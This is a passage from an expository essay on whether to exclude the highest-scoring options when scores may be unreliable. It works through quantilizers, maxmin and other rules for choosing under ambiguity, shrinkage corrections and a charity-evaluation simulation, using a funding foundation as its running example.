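Trimming is now much better than a uniform pick from the top tenth, but the third policy is better still. It makes each plan in the top 1% a fifth as likely to be chosen as each plan in the band. Errors in the top 1% can be five times as large, but the lower probability offsets this. The foundation therefore sometimes gets a plan with one of the highest scores without increasing its worst-case expected loss. That loss falls slightly because the choice is spread over more plans.

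The same argument works for any finite allowance for error. If errors at score u can be s(u) times as large as a standard error, the largest expected loss is k times the largest value of w × s(u). The best policy gives every action above some threshold a multiple proportional to 1/s(u). This multiple falls as scores become less reliable, but it reaches zero only if errors have no limit.

Someone who can choose only between keeping the top 1% and removing it should remove it once errors there can be more than about 1.3 times as large as elsewhere. Under this kind of limit, trimming roughly approximates a better policy.

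### A separate limit for each action

In the cases so far, a large error on one plan leaves less room for errors on the others. The foundation might instead know a limit e(u) on how far a plan with score u could fall short, but nothing that links the errors of different plans. In the worst case, every plan falls short by its full limit, so a plan with score u is worth u − e(u). The best policy is then to choose the plan with the highest u − e(u).

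Maxmin expected utility excludes high scores where e(u) grows faster than u. If e(u) = 0.1 × exp(u), this happens above a score of ln 10, or about 2.30.

| Score | Largest possible error | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 1.26 |
| 2.30 | 1.00 | 1.30 |
| 3 | 2.01 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 5.46 | −1.46 |

With standard normal scores, 2.30 is almost exactly the 99th percentile, so the foundation should take the action at that percentile, as the original LessWrong question suggested. This result depends on the numbers chosen. If e(u) were half the score, the guaranteed value would be u/2, and the highest-scoring plan would be best even though it would have the largest possible error. As with regression to the mean, an error that grows with the score is not enough to rule out the highest-scoring plan.

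A foundation that insists on a random draw should not exclude plans scoring above 2.30. Under this limit, plans in the top 1% have an average guaranteed value of 1.14, compared with 1.11 for the rest of the top tenth, so removing them would slightly lower the guarantee, even though guaranteed value falls as the score rises throughout the top 1%. The best cut for a draw from the top tenth is at a score of about 2.85, which excludes only the top 0.2% of plans and raises the guarantee by less than 0.01. Giving up the random draw raises the guarantee much more, to 1.30.

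### Gillen's limit on surprise

Gillen (2023) assumes that true values lie between 0 and 1 and that the chooser has a probability distribution, which may be wrong, for the true value of each action. The log loss for an action is minus the logarithm of the density that this distribution gives to the action's true value, so it is high when the true value is a surprise. The chooser knows an upper limit B on the average log loss across the base distribution, perhaps from a set of checked cases.

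Next, Gillen uses this limit to derive one for the policy. Log losses can be negative, so Gillen first adds a constant C that makes them all zero or more. Then, if the policy makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as before, its average loss is at most (B + C)/q. The guarantee is the policy's lowest expected value over all true values that satisfy this new limit.

Gillen had no formula for the best policy and searched for it numerically in small examples, with B set at more than ten times the actual average loss. Some solutions were ordinary quantilizers, while others excluded the highest-scoring actions because the estimates for those actions were too noisy. A commenter argued that the best policy always gives the same multiple to every action it uses, because otherwise the chooser could move probability to better actions without changing q. Gillen agreed and concluded that the solution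 resembles top-q selection with actions ranked by a worst-case value, which depends on the policy, instead of by score.

A simpler example shows why this limit can exclude the top plans entirely, while the limit in the previous example only made them less likely to be chosen. Suppose the chooser's distributions are normal, with a standard deviation of 3 for plans in the top 1% and 0.5 for the rest of the top tenth. The log loss is then half the squared error, with error measured in standard deviations, plus a term that depends only on the standard deviation. Suppose this squared error averages at most 0.1 over the base distribution. The table compares the guarantee under this limit with the guarantee when the limit is carried over to the policy, as in Gillen's method.

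| Policy | Guarantee, original limit | Guarantee, carried-over limit |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10%, untrimmed | 0.694 | 0.694 |
| Each top-1% plan 8% as likely as each plan in the band | 1.134 | 1.063 |
| Trimmed band | 1.127 | 1.127 |

Under the original limit, a large error on a rarely chosen plan counts in full toward the limit but hardly lowers the policy's expected value, so it is safe to keep a small chance of choosing the top plans. The carried-over limit weights errors by the policy's own probabilities, so a rarely chosen plan can have an enormous error that counts little toward the limit. Even a small chance of choosing such a plan then lowers the guarantee.

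In this example, what the chooser knows is a reason to choose noisy top plans much less often, but the reason to exclude them entirely comes from loosening the limit. Gillen acknowledges that the carried-over limit is usually loose, but considers that appropriate because strong selection favours actions whose errors raise their scores. This is plausible, but it is an extra assumption about how selection affects the errors.

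### Almost any policy is best for some worst case

Another commenter on Gillen's post objected that nearly every method of restraining an optimiser is the best response to some worst case. It is therefore easy to show that a policy solves some maxmin problem, and the hard part is showing that the chooser faces that problem.

Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022) give this objection formal support in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*. They prove that maximising a score minus a convex policy regularizer, a penalty for departing from a base policy, is the same as maximising the worst case over a set of changes to the score. The shape of this set depends on the penalty.

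For example, a penalty of 1/β times the KL divergence corresponds to a set of errors in which the average of exp(β × overestimate) across the base distribution is at most 1. The best policy reweights each action's base probability in proportion to exp(β × score), as soft best-of-n does. With standard normal scores and β = 1, its mean score is 1 and its worst-case expected value is 0.5. This policy strongly favours the highest-scoring actions, but it is a maxmin solution, as are Gillen's policies that exclude them.

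A worst case that justifies trimming is also easy to construct. Suppose errors in the top 1% have no limit, while the average overestimate among all other actions, counted over the whole base distribution, is at most about 0.034. With normal scores, the best policy is then exactly the band between the 90th and 99th percentiles. But the cut at the 99th percentile follows directly from assuming unlimited errors above it, so the calculation determines only the lower end of the band.

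Worst-case criteria can also fail to distinguish between very different policies. *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2021) considers a chooser who has a fixed number of observations of each option and wants to limit regret, the value lost by not choosing the best option. Pessimistic rules lower uncertain estimates, optimistic rules raise them, and neutral rules leave them unchanged. With suitable settings, all three kinds have nearly the smallest possible worst-case regret, so this criterion gives no reason to prefer pessimistic rules.

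A policy can also do well where its guarantee does not apply. Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which the score was only a rough guide to performance, and in all three they did better than systems trained to maximise the score. The conditions for the guarantee held only in a pinball game, where the score could be too high but never too low. In that game, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than plain imitation of the demonstrations. They did best on a different task, making a simulated robot hop. The experiments did not include a trimmed policy.

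### When randomising helps

A random draw can't beat the best single option when the probabilities are known, but it can under maxmin expected utility if a bad case for one action is not also a bad case for the others. If the limit is on the average overestimate, an error of 50 on one plan leaves no error for the other 999, so choosing at random among 100 plans reduces the largest expected loss from 50 to 0.5. If each plan has its own limit, all of them can be at their worst at once. The guarantee for a random draw is then the average of the individual guarantees, so the foundation should choose the plan with the highest guarantee.

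Carey points out that some methods that seem to combine caution with optimisation lose this protection. For example, a system might subtract a penalty for unusualness from each action's score, then choose the action with the highest result. This usually selects a single action. If the base distribution covers a continuous range of actions, it gives any single action a probability of zero, so there is no limit to how much the score could overestimate the chosen action's value.

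Randomising also helps only if the errors cannot depend on the result of the draw. If an applicant corrupts one plan knowing that the foundation picks at random from the top tenth, the foundation will probably pick a different plan. But a contractor who starts to cut corners after winning the contract does the same damage however the foundation chose the winner.

In 1961 the economist Howard Raiffa argued against ambiguity aversion on the grounds that a randomising device can turn uncertainty into ordinary risk, as *Randomize at your own Risk* explains. Someone who tosses a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on in urn B has a 50% chance of winning whatever the urn contains. The bet is therefore worth $50, the same as a bet on urn A, so there is no reason to pay extra for the known urn.

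Saito (2011), in *Preference for Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion*, replies that the order of the draw and the coin toss matters. If the ball is drawn first, the coin gives an even chance of winning whatever the ball's colour. If the coin is tossed first, the person then holds an ordinary bet on urn B, whose worst-case value is still $30. Gilboa and Schmeidler use Anscombe and Aumann's framework, which assumes that people are indifferent between the two orders. Saito proposes a weaker assumption that allows people to prefer one order to the other. *Preferences for Flexibility and Randomization under Uncertainty* (Saito, 2015) shows how to tell from a person's choices whether that person believes that randomising removes the effects of uncertainty.

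The foundation faces the same problem after its own draw. Before the draw, top-10% selection guarantees an expected value of about 1.25. Suppose the draw then picks a plan with a score of 2. If the foundation applies the maxmin rule again to that plan alone, then in the worst case all the error falls on the plan and it is worth −48. The foundation would refuse to fund it, and would refuse any other plan the draw could have picked. To benefit from randomising, the foundation has to commit to funding the drawn plan before it knows which one that is.

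## Other rules for choosing when probabilities are unknown

Maxmin expected utility ranks each policy by its lowest expected value across the candidate distributions. Other rules also consider the higher expected values, compare policies under each distribution separately, or weight the distributions by plausibility. Two decision-makers with the same information but different rules can therefore disagree about whether to leave out the highest-scoring action.

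Suppose the foundation has narrowed its choice to three plans. The distributions it considers possible give each plan a range of expected values:

| Plan | Lowest expected value | Highest expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Middle | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| Top-scoring | 0 | 6 |

The middle plan is never worse than the safe one, because its lowest value equals the safe plan's highest, so the foundation only has to choose between the middle plan and the top-scoring one. Under maxmin, it picks the middle plan, which guarantees at least 1.6.

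Some rules do not settle which plan to choose. One is E-admissibility, which keeps every option that is best under at least one of the distributions, so here it would keep both plans. *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) compares it with other rules.

### Weighing the worst case against the best

In 1951 the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed scoring each option by a weighted average of its worst and best cases. If the worst case has weight w, the middle plan scores 1.6w + 2.8(1 − w) and the top-scoring plan scores 6(1 − w). The middle plan scores higher only if w is more than two-thirds. With equal weights, the top-scoring plan scores 3.0 and the middle plan scores 2.2.

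The Hurwicz score depends only on a plan's best and worst outcomes. Suppose one plan is worth 6 in the first nine of ten possible cases and 0 in the tenth, while another is worth 6 in the first case and 0 in the other nine. Both get the same score, whatever the weight.

*Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) explains how Hurwicz reached this position from four conditions that look harmless:

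- Preferences are consistent with one another.
- An option that does at least as well in every case is at least as good.
- It makes no difference which case produces which value.
- Merging two cases makes no difference if each option has the same value in both.

The last condition prevents the chooser from counting cases. The foundation could merge the nine good cases of the first plan into one, or split its bad case into nine, so "nine out of ten" has no fixed meaning without probabilities. But the first plan is never worse than the second and is better in eight cases, and anyone who strictly prefers it for that reason contradicts the four conditions. A commenter on the post suggests that this is a consequence of refusing to assign probabilities, since nothing else would justify a particular weight for the cases in between.

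### Limiting regret

The statistician Leonard Savage proposed choosing the option with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is the value lost by not choosing the best option. Suppose each plan's value can be anywhere in its range, regardless of the other plans' values.

| Plan | Case with the most regret | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Top-scoring plan worth 6, safe plan worth 1.4 | 4.6 |
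| Middle | Top-scoring plan worth 6, middle plan worth 1.6 | 4.4 |
| Top-scoring | Middle plan worth 2.8, top-scoring plan worth 0 | 2.8 |

The foundation now picks the top-scoring plan, because it would regret missing a value of 6 more than ending up with nothing. If it can use a lottery, its best option is to pick the top-scoring plan with 61% probability and the middle plan otherwise, which reduces its maximum expected regret to 1.7.

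This result depends on which other plans are available. Suppose there is a second speculative plan, also worth between 0 and 6 and independent of the first. Each speculative plan now has a maximum regret of 6, because it could be worthless while the other is worth 6. The middle plan's maximum regret is still 4.4, so the foundation switches to it, although the original plans have not changed. A lottery between the two speculative plans would have a maximum regret of only 3, but with four or more such plans, the middle plan is best even if lotteries are allowed.

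A rule violates independence of irrelevant alternatives if adding an option can change how it ranks the existing ones. When Herman Chernoff showed Savage that minimax regret violates this principle, Savage defended the rule for a while and then agreed that it was wrong. *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences* (Stoye, 2011) instead treats such violations as the behaviour that reveals a person's ambiguity. The practical difficulty with trimming is that a foundation could keep or exclude the same plan depending on how many similar plans were submitted.

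### A trusted distribution that may be wrong

The contamination model describes a chooser who mostly trusts one distribution but thinks that, with probability ε, it is completely wrong. Nishimura and Ozaki (2002), in *An Axiomatic Approach to ε-contamination*, derive conditions on preferences under which an option's value is

(1 − ε) × (expected utility under the trusted distribution) + ε × (utility of its worst outcome).

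This rule is maxmin over every mixture that gives the trusted distribution a weight of 1 − ε and any distribution a weight of ε. When ε is zero, it becomes ordinary expected utility.

Suppose the trusted distribution gives the three plans expected values of 1.5, 2.2 and 3.0, and the worst outcome of each is −20.

| Plan | Value if ε is 10% for every plan | ε rising with the score | Value with rising ε |
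|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | −0.65 | 1% | 1.29 |
| Middle | −0.02 | 2% | 1.76 |
| Top-scoring | 0.70 | 10% | 0.70 |

Using the same ε and the same worst outcome for every plan lowers all the values but cannot change their order, because it shrinks the differences between plans in the same proportion and subtracts the same amount from each. To justify trimming, the foundation therefore needs a reason to distrust high scores more than others, not just a general distrust of the scores. If ε is 2% for the middle plan, the foundation should reject the top-scoring plan only if that plan's ε is above about 5.4%.

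Nishimura and Ozaki's own model uses the same ε for all options, so only the worst outcomes can differ. At an ε of 2%, the foundation would prefer the middle plan only if the top-scoring plan's worst outcome were below about −59, almost three times as bad as the middle plan's.

If ε varies with the score, the calculation is the same as the earlier break-even calculation for harmful actions, with ε replacing the share of harmful actions. A foundation that can specify how ε changes with the score has therefore supplied most of the probabilities that were assumed to be unknown.

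### Degrees of aversion to ambiguity

Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, separate what a person believes about the candidate distributions from how much the person dislikes not knowing which is right. One of their examples is a manager whose experts disagree about a venture's chances and who trusts some experts more than others. For each option, the manager calculates the expected utility according to each expert, applies an increasing function φ to each result, and averages the results by the experts' credibility. In symbols, the value of an option f is

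E_μ[φ(E_π[u(f)])],

where π is one candidate distribution, μ gives the probability that each π is the right one, and u is the utility function.

If φ is a straight line, the two averages combine into one, and the manager maximises ordinary expected utility under the average of the experts' distributions. If φ is concave, the manager dislikes disagreement among the experts, just as a person with a concave utility function dislikes risk. A constant degree of aversion α corresponds to φ(x) = −(1/α)exp(−αx).

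Suppose two equally credible analysts advise the foundation. One gives every plan the low end of its range, and the other gives the high end. The table shows each plan's value as the known expected value that the foundation would find equally good.

| Aversion α | Safe | Middle | Top-scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 2.20 | 3.00 |
| 0.1 | 1.50 | 2.18 | 2.56 |
| 0.2 | 1.50 | 2.16 | 2.15 |
| 1 | 1.50 | 2.03 | 0.69 |
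| 10 | 1.46 | 1.67 | 0.07 |
| No limit | 1.40 | 1.60 | 0 |

The foundation leaves out the top-scoring plan once α is above about 0.196. At that point it would give up a plan that averages 3.0 across the two analysts for a known expected value of 2.16. As α grows without limit, the ranking approaches that of maxmin, which Klibanoff and colleagues describe as the extreme case of infinite aversion.

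The choice also depends on how likely each analyst is to be right. With α at 1, the foundation still picks the top-scoring plan if the pessimistic analyst has less than about a 7% chance of being right. With no aversion, it picks that plan unless the chance exceeds two-thirds. The Hurwicz weight has the same threshold because the two calculations are then identical.

Aversion can vary with the chooser's wealth, so whether to exclude the top-scoring plan can depend on wealth as well as on the scores. If φ is the logarithm, a foundation with no other resources rejects the top-scoring plan, because the logarithm of zero is negative infinity. If the foundation already has resources worth 10, the top-scoring plan leaves it with the equivalent of 12.6 and the middle plan with 12.2, so it picks the top-scoring plan.

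The original derivation uses people's preferences over bets on which distribution is right, but such bets may be impossible to settle. *Model and Predictive Uncertainty* (Denti and Pomatto, 2022) starts from preferences over more ordinary options instead. It covers the case where the person believes that enough data would reveal the right distribution, as a foundation might if it could check many plans.

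### Is maxmin too pessimistic?

One objection to maxmin, easy to see from the smooth model, is that it ignores how credible a distribution is once the chooser considers it at all. In the example, the foundation rejects the top-scoring plan even if 99 analysts value it at 6 and only one values it at 0.

One reply is that the set can be limited to distributions the chooser takes seriously, so a chooser who finds the lone analyst unconvincing can leave that analyst's distribution out. Another is to keep the doubtful distributions but give them less weight, as *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (Halpern and Leung, 2013) does for regret. If the foundation considers only the two cases that produced the regrets of 4.4 and 2.8, and multiplies each regret by the weight of its case, it switches to the middle plan when the case that favours the top-scoring plan has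 less than 64% of the other's weight.

A chooser who gives weights to the candidate distributions could go further and give them probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* points out that if the chooser then simply averages the distributions using those probabilities, the result is a single distribution, which leaves no room for ambiguity aversion. It also quotes the philosopher Mark Kaplan's charge that demanding a single number means "advocating false precision". On where to stop, it takes the pragmatic view that a model should be no more complex than the problem requires.

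A related objection is that maxmin considers the worst case however bad that case is for every option. Suppose the foundation adds a distribution under which a recession makes the safe, middle and top-scoring plans worth −5.0, −5.1 and −5.2. Under maxmin, it must now pick the safe plan to gain 0.1 in a recession, although the middle plan is at least as good in every other case. Under minimax regret, the recession hardly matters, because no plan is then more than 0.2 worse than the best. Puppe and Schlag (2006) show that the usual conditions for justifying maxmin allow a chooser to ignore such a case if its payoffs are lower than those in every other case. When payoffs in different cases overlap, the same conditions still lead to maxmin.

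*Objective and Subjective Rationality* gives maxmin a more limited role. Under its definition, a choice is objectively rational if it has at least as high an expected utility as the alternative under every distribution in the set, as the middle plan does compared with the safe one. Maxmin provides a way to decide when the distributions disagree, as they do about the top-scoring plan. This explains how a cautious person could reach the rule, but it does not show that someone who used a Hurwicz weight of one-half in the same situation would be making a mistake.

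### Who draws the set?

Much therefore depends on which distributions the chooser includes. In the earlier example of the foundation that does not know what share of its scores are unreliable, drawing from between the 90th and 99th percentiles was better than drawing from the whole top 10% only if that share exceeded a threshold somewhere between 1% and 2%.

Under maxmin, the foundation does not trim if it considers shares of up to 2%, because the lowest value is 1.49 for the top 10% and 1.48 for the band. It trims if it considers shares of up to 5%, because the lowest values are then 1.36 and 1.48. Minimax regret leads to the same choices. With shares of up to 2%, the largest regret is 0.02 for not trimming and 0.08 for trimming, but with shares of up to 5%, the largest regret for not trimming rises to 0.12.

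Klibanoff and colleagues argue that the set in Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem mixes information with taste. A foundation that includes 5% in its set may have evidence that such shares occur, or it may just be cautious, and one cannot tell which from its choices. Defenders can accept this, since the theorem describes the set that a person's choices imply, which need not match the person's information. But a foundation deciding whether to trim cannot infer the set from its choices, because it has not made them yet.

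Adusumilli (2026), in *You've Got to Be Efficient*, proposes a more systematic way to choose the set of probability distributions. The chooser starts with a model of the data that may be wrong, combines it with every possible prior distribution, and then adds all distributions within a fixed KL divergence of these. The best decision is then the ordinary worst-case decision under a modified loss function that gives exponentially more weight to large losses. The chooser still has to set the permitted divergence, but this one judgement replaces many.

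A very broad set has another drawback, which the encyclopedia calls belief inertia. Suppose the foundation's set includes every probability from 0 to 1 that its top scores are mostly errors. Whatever it finds when it checks some plans, the set will still include every probability between 0 and 1. If it had started with a range of 10% to 90%, evidence nine times as likely if the top scores are sound as if they are mostly errors would have changed the range to about 1% to 50%. The statistician Peter Walley accepted that complete ignorance leads to no useful conclusions, but replied that only slightly narrower sets can produce reasonable ones.

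### Choices made in sequence

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, object that ambiguity aversion leads to behaviour most economists would consider irrational, such as avoiding information. The foundation's lottery over its top 10% is an example. The guarantee no longer held once the foundation learned which plan it had drawn, so a foundation that could not commit itself would prefer not to know the result. Etner, Jeleva and Tallon (2009), in *Decision theory under uncertainty*, list this critique and the replies to it among the field's continuing "hot debates".

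Some sets of distributions avoid the inconsistency if the timing of information is fixed in advance. But the foundation would need a set that includes cases where the error falls on whichever plan the foundation draws. The guarantee would then be as low before the draw as after it, and randomising would no longer offer any protection.

The philosopher Adam Elga raised a similar problem about bets offered one after another. Suppose the foundation knows that exactly one of two plans will succeed but has no idea which. The successful plan brings 15 and the other loses 10. Each plan has a worst case of −10, so a foundation that applies the maxmin rule to each separately rejects both, even though funding both would bring 5 for certain. Elga concluded that no rule for sets of probabilities could forbid rejecting both, but others found rules that do, and Elga acknowledged this in an erratum. According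 to the encyclopedia, rules that merely permit the rejection may also be legitimate. Either way, a foundation that uses a worst-case rule should apply it to a whole funding policy, because excluding risky plans one at a time can forgo a certain gain.

### A guarantee is different from a higher expected value

When a foundation uses maxmin to exclude the top-scoring plan, it raises the lowest expected value it might face from 0 to 1.6. True expected value also rises from 0 to 1.6 if the pessimistic analyst's distribution is right, but falls from 6 to 2.8 if the optimistic analyst's is.

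In the smooth model, a foundation with α at 1 that thinks the analysts equally credible picks the middle plan, although by its own probabilities that plan has an expected value of 2.2 and the top-scoring plan 3.0. It gives up 0.8 in expected value to reduce its exposure to the analysts' disagreement. This may be sensible for a foundation that would have to close if the plan brought nothing, but a foundation that cares only about expected value has no reason to make this trade.

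The rules can also agree on trimming when it is a mistake. Suppose the foundation considers shares of unreliable scores from 0.1% to 5%.

| Rule | When the foundation trims |
|---|---|
| Maxmin | Always, for a lowest value of 1.48 instead of 1.36 |
| Hurwicz | If the worst case has more than about a third of the weight |
| Minimax regret | Always, for a maximum regret of 0.08 instead of 0.12 |
| Smooth model, with shares of 0.1%, 1%, 2% and 5% equally likely | With any degree of ambiguity aversion |

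A foundation that follows any of these rules will trim, as long as it puts at least a third of the Hurwicz weight on the worst case. Trimming loses 0.03 in true expected value if the real share is 1% and gains 0.12 if it is 5%. It works like insurance because the trimmed band is worth about 1.5 at both shares, while the value of the whole top 10% varies from 1.36 to 1.57.

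## Correcting the score, or setting the cut from checked cases

So far, the foundation has taken its scores as they are and decided which ones to avoid. If it knows how scores and true values vary together, it can instead correct each score and choose the plan with the highest corrected score.

Let x stand for whatever else the foundation knows about a plan, such as how carefully someone assessed it. With the right joint distribution, the foundation can calculate each plan's expected true value given both its score and x, called the posterior mean. As with the curve m, no policy has a higher expected value than taking the plan with the highest posterior mean. Trimming can at best match this policy, because a foundation that knew the posterior means would already pass over the bad plans.

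*The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes Smith and Winkler's recommendation to rank options by posterior mean, which also removes the optimizer's curse. A posterior mean is right on average for given scores. The foundation knows the scores when it chooses, so choosing by them cannot introduce a bias. An unbiased score lacks this protection because it is right on average for a given true value, which the foundation doesn't know.

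### Shrinking unreliable scores

Smith and Winkler's correction for normally distributed values and errors is

corrected value = α × score + (1 − α) × μ, where α = 1 / (1 + σ²/τ²).

Here μ is the value the chooser expected before seeing the score, τ is the standard deviation of true values among similar actions, and σ is the standard deviation of the error. The correction is the straight line m(u) from the normal case, except that each action can have its own slope. Statisticians call it shrinkage because it pulls scores towards μ, and it pulls unreliable scores furthest.

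Suppose true values average 50 with a standard deviation of 10, and the foundation has four plans:

| Plan | Score | Standard deviation of error | α | Corrected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 10 | 0.5 | 65 |
| B | 95 | 20 | 0.2 | 59 |
| C | 95 | 10 | 0.5 | 72.5 |
| D | 85 | 20 | 0.2 | 57 |

Plan B scores 15 points more than plan A but is worth 6 less on average. B would need a score of 125 to be worth as much as A. If the foundation excluded every plan scoring above 90, it would rightly prefer A to B, but it would also lose C, the best plan, and keep D, the worst. The two excluded plans are worth 65.75 on average, and the two remaining plans 61.

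A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example with ten boxes of gold coins. One box is accurately labeled 50. The other nine each contain 45 coins, but their labels include errors as large as the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die, and the highest label is 60. Someone choosing by label alone would have to discard exactly the top five boxes to reach the best one. If they knew which label was accurate, they could see that the box labeled 50 was probably a better choice than the one labeled 60.

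Shrinkage changes the ranking only if α or μ differs between actions. Coey and Hung (2022) note in *Empirical Bayes Selection for Value Maximization* that normal errors with equal variance leave the order unchanged. Unequal errors can leave it unchanged too. If one kind of plan has errors twice as large as another's and true values twice as spread out, both kinds have the same α, and the order stays the same if they also share the same μ.

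The foundation can estimate τ without checking any true values if it knows the size of the errors, because the variance of the scores is the variance of the true values plus the average variance of the errors. *Shrink Responsibly* (Hull and Kolesár, 2026) applies this method to estimates of how much schools in Charlotte, North Carolina, raise test scores. The estimates for elementary schools have a standard deviation of 0.121, and subtracting the average error variance gives an estimated standard deviation of 0.109 for the true effects. The paper then selects the top and bottom quarters of 172 school-grade combinations. Switching from raw to corrected estimates changes the status of only six, because most of the estimates are about equally reliable.

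### The charity simulation

The blogger titotal, in *The best cause will disappoint you*, simulates a case in which reliability varies much more. A charity evaluator compares 30 interventions, whose true effects are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 100 lives per million dollars. Half are "grounded", and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of 50. The other half are "speculative", and their errors have a standard deviation of 200. The two groups are equally effective on average.

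Over 10,000 runs, a speculative intervention had the highest estimate 93% of the time. According to titotal, ignoring speculative interventions and funding the grounded one with the highest estimate saved nearly twice as many lives as funding the one with the highest estimate overall. A direct calculation from the same distributions gives about 155 lives for the first approach and 90 for the second.

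The shrinkage formula multiplies grounded estimates by 0.8 and speculative ones by 0.2, so a speculative intervention needs an estimate four times as high to rank equally. With this correction, the evaluator picked a grounded intervention 90% of the time and got the best average result, about 157 lives saved. This is only 1% more than the result from simply excluding speculative interventions.

Excluding speculative interventions differs from trimming because the evaluator excludes them for their weak evidence, not their high estimates. If the evaluator saw only the estimates, trimming would achieve almost nothing, because any estimate between 200 and 400 would have an expected true effect of between 80 and 86 lives. The improvement from 90 to 155 comes from knowing which estimates are reliable.

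### The corrected score is also an estimate

To apply the correction, the evaluator needs to know how much true effects and errors vary, but titotal points out that it can observe neither directly. It also needs to know whether the errors are correlated, the shapes of the distributions, and how many lucky estimates scrutiny has already removed. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* objected that adjusting the estimates only produces new estimates.

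Suppose the evaluator believes that speculative errors have a standard deviation of 100, when it is actually 200. It then multiplies speculative estimates by 0.5 instead of 0.2 and picks a speculative intervention about 69% of the time. It expects to save 210 lives but saves 120. Without any correction, it would expect to save 392 and save 90. The mistaken correction removes most of the gap between expected and actual lives saved and improves the choice, but it still does worse than excluding speculative interventions, because the evaluator now selects interventions whose reliability it has overestimated.

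Fischer and colleagues expected this pattern in their report from AI Safety Camp. They hoped that maximising a corrected estimate would do less damage than maximising the raw one, because the corrected estimate is closer to the true values. But they doubted that correcting the correction's own mistakes would help further, since a chooser that made the first correction well has already used everything it knows.

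Demski (2019), in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, makes a stronger objection: if a nearly correct measure is unsafe to maximise, so is a weighted average of several, because the average is itself only nearly correct. Suppose a chooser gives 40% probability to the true measure of value and 30% to each of two wrong ones. One action is worth −10 on the true measure and 10 on both of the others, and a second action is worth 1 on all three. The chooser picks the first because its average is higher, 2 against 1. Demski notes that any measure with a weight below one-half could be completely overridden in this way. A commenter replied that this is less likely if the true measure falls steeply when something important is lost. In the example, a value of −20 instead of −10 would lower the first action's average to −2, and the chooser would reject it.

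Choosing the action with the highest posterior mean is still best for someone whose probabilities are right. Demski argues that a practical system cannot count on having such probabilities, because the world is more complicated than any model the system can use. Many methods of learning from data guarantee good results only if one of the hypotheses they consider is exactly true. Experience can correct estimates that are regularly too high, but it helps little with extreme values that the chooser has rarely met.

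### When a crude cut does better than a correction

Some mistakes in a correction are more serious than others. Coey and Hung prove that a chooser who estimates the distribution of true values from the data loses little value if that distribution belongs to the family the chooser assumes. Halving the error in the estimated distribution cuts the lost value to about a quarter of what it was. A small error changes the decision for only a few options near the cut-off, and those wrongly chosen are worth almost as much as the ones that should have replaced them. The proof assumes that the errors in the scores are normally distributed and that their size is unrelated to true value.

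Those assumptions can matter a lot. The table shows the expected lives saved in titotal's simulation and in a variation where the true effects of speculative interventions have a standard deviation of 300 instead of 100.

| Rule | Original simulation | More varied speculative effects |
|---|---|---|
| Highest raw estimate | 90 | 434 |
| Exclude speculative interventions | 155 | 155 |
| Correction with the right figures | 157 | 434 |
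| Correction that halves the speculative errors | 120 | 434 |
| Correction that assumes all true effects vary equally | 157 | 290 |

In the original simulation, excluding speculative interventions is almost as good as a perfect correction and needs no figures. In the variation, it loses nearly two-thirds of the value. A correction that wrongly assumes equal variation is also harmful there, and leaving the estimates uncorrected is better. Hull and Kolesár describe a similar result by Mehta, in which raw estimates pick better teachers than corrected ones because teachers with extreme effects, good or bad, have smaller classes and therefore noisier estimates. Hull and Kolesár show that shrinkage reliably reduces the average squared error if outliers are measured at least as precisely as other cases. When that condition fails, they recommend letting μ and τ vary with the precision of the estimate.

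A wrong μ can do similar damage. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) notes that if the chooser assumes true effects average zero, shrinkage becomes more excessive as the true effects get larger.

A correction can also fail because it assumes the wrong error distribution. In the earlier pool, where 5% of scores were unreliable and the foundation could not tell which, a score of 5 had an expected value of 0.22. Assuming a single normal error distribution with the right overall variance would give 2.01 instead. That correction multiplies every score by about 0.4, so the ranking stays the same and the foundation would still fund the highest-scoring of its 1,000 plans, for an expected value of about 0.44. Choosing from the trimmed band does much better, with an average of 1.48.

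Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, show that even a very accurate model can be badly wrong at its highest prediction. In a version of their example, the benefit of a treatment rises steadily with the dose, reaches 100 at 99% of the maximum dose, and then drops to zero at the maximum. An analyst fits a straight line through zero, using unlimited data on doses spread evenly over the whole range. The line's typical error is only about 6, because it is badly wrong only in the last 1% of the range. But its highest prediction, 99.5, is for the maximum dose, which has no benefit, and more data from the same range would not correct this. Leaving out the top 1% of doses and choosing the highest that remains would give a benefit of almost 100.

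A crude cut does better than a correction when the chooser has good reason to think scores fail in a particular region but cannot say by how much, and does not expect that region to contain most of the value. The cut requires one fairly reliable judgement instead of the several doubtful ones needed for a correction. The charity evaluator GiveWell does something like this by limiting its top charities fund to interventions with a large body of randomised trials. titotal approves of this limit and thinks it avoids most of the problem. GiveWell also makes rougher corrections, such as multiplying the estimated income gains from deworming by 0.13 because they rest almost entirely on follow-ups to one experiment.

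Ben-Haim asks where the probabilities for Smith and Winkler's correction should come from, and offers a rule that doesn't need them. The chooser sets the lowest acceptable value and picks the action that could tolerate the largest error, relative to its usual error, before falling below that value. If the foundation needs a plan worth at least 60, plan A (score 80, usual error 10) can tolerate twice its usual error and plan B (score 95, usual error 20) only 1.75 times, so the foundation picks A. If it needs at least 70, it picks B, which can tolerate 1.25 times its usual error, while A can tolerate only its usual error. Like the shrinkage formula, this rule can pass over a high score because it is unreliable, but the choice depends on the value the foundation needs instead of on an assumed average.

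### Estimating the cut from checked cases

If the foundation knows the true values of some past plans, it can apply the exact test directly, without a model of the errors. To compare the mean of the removed slice, a, with the mean of the remaining band, b, it can take these steps:

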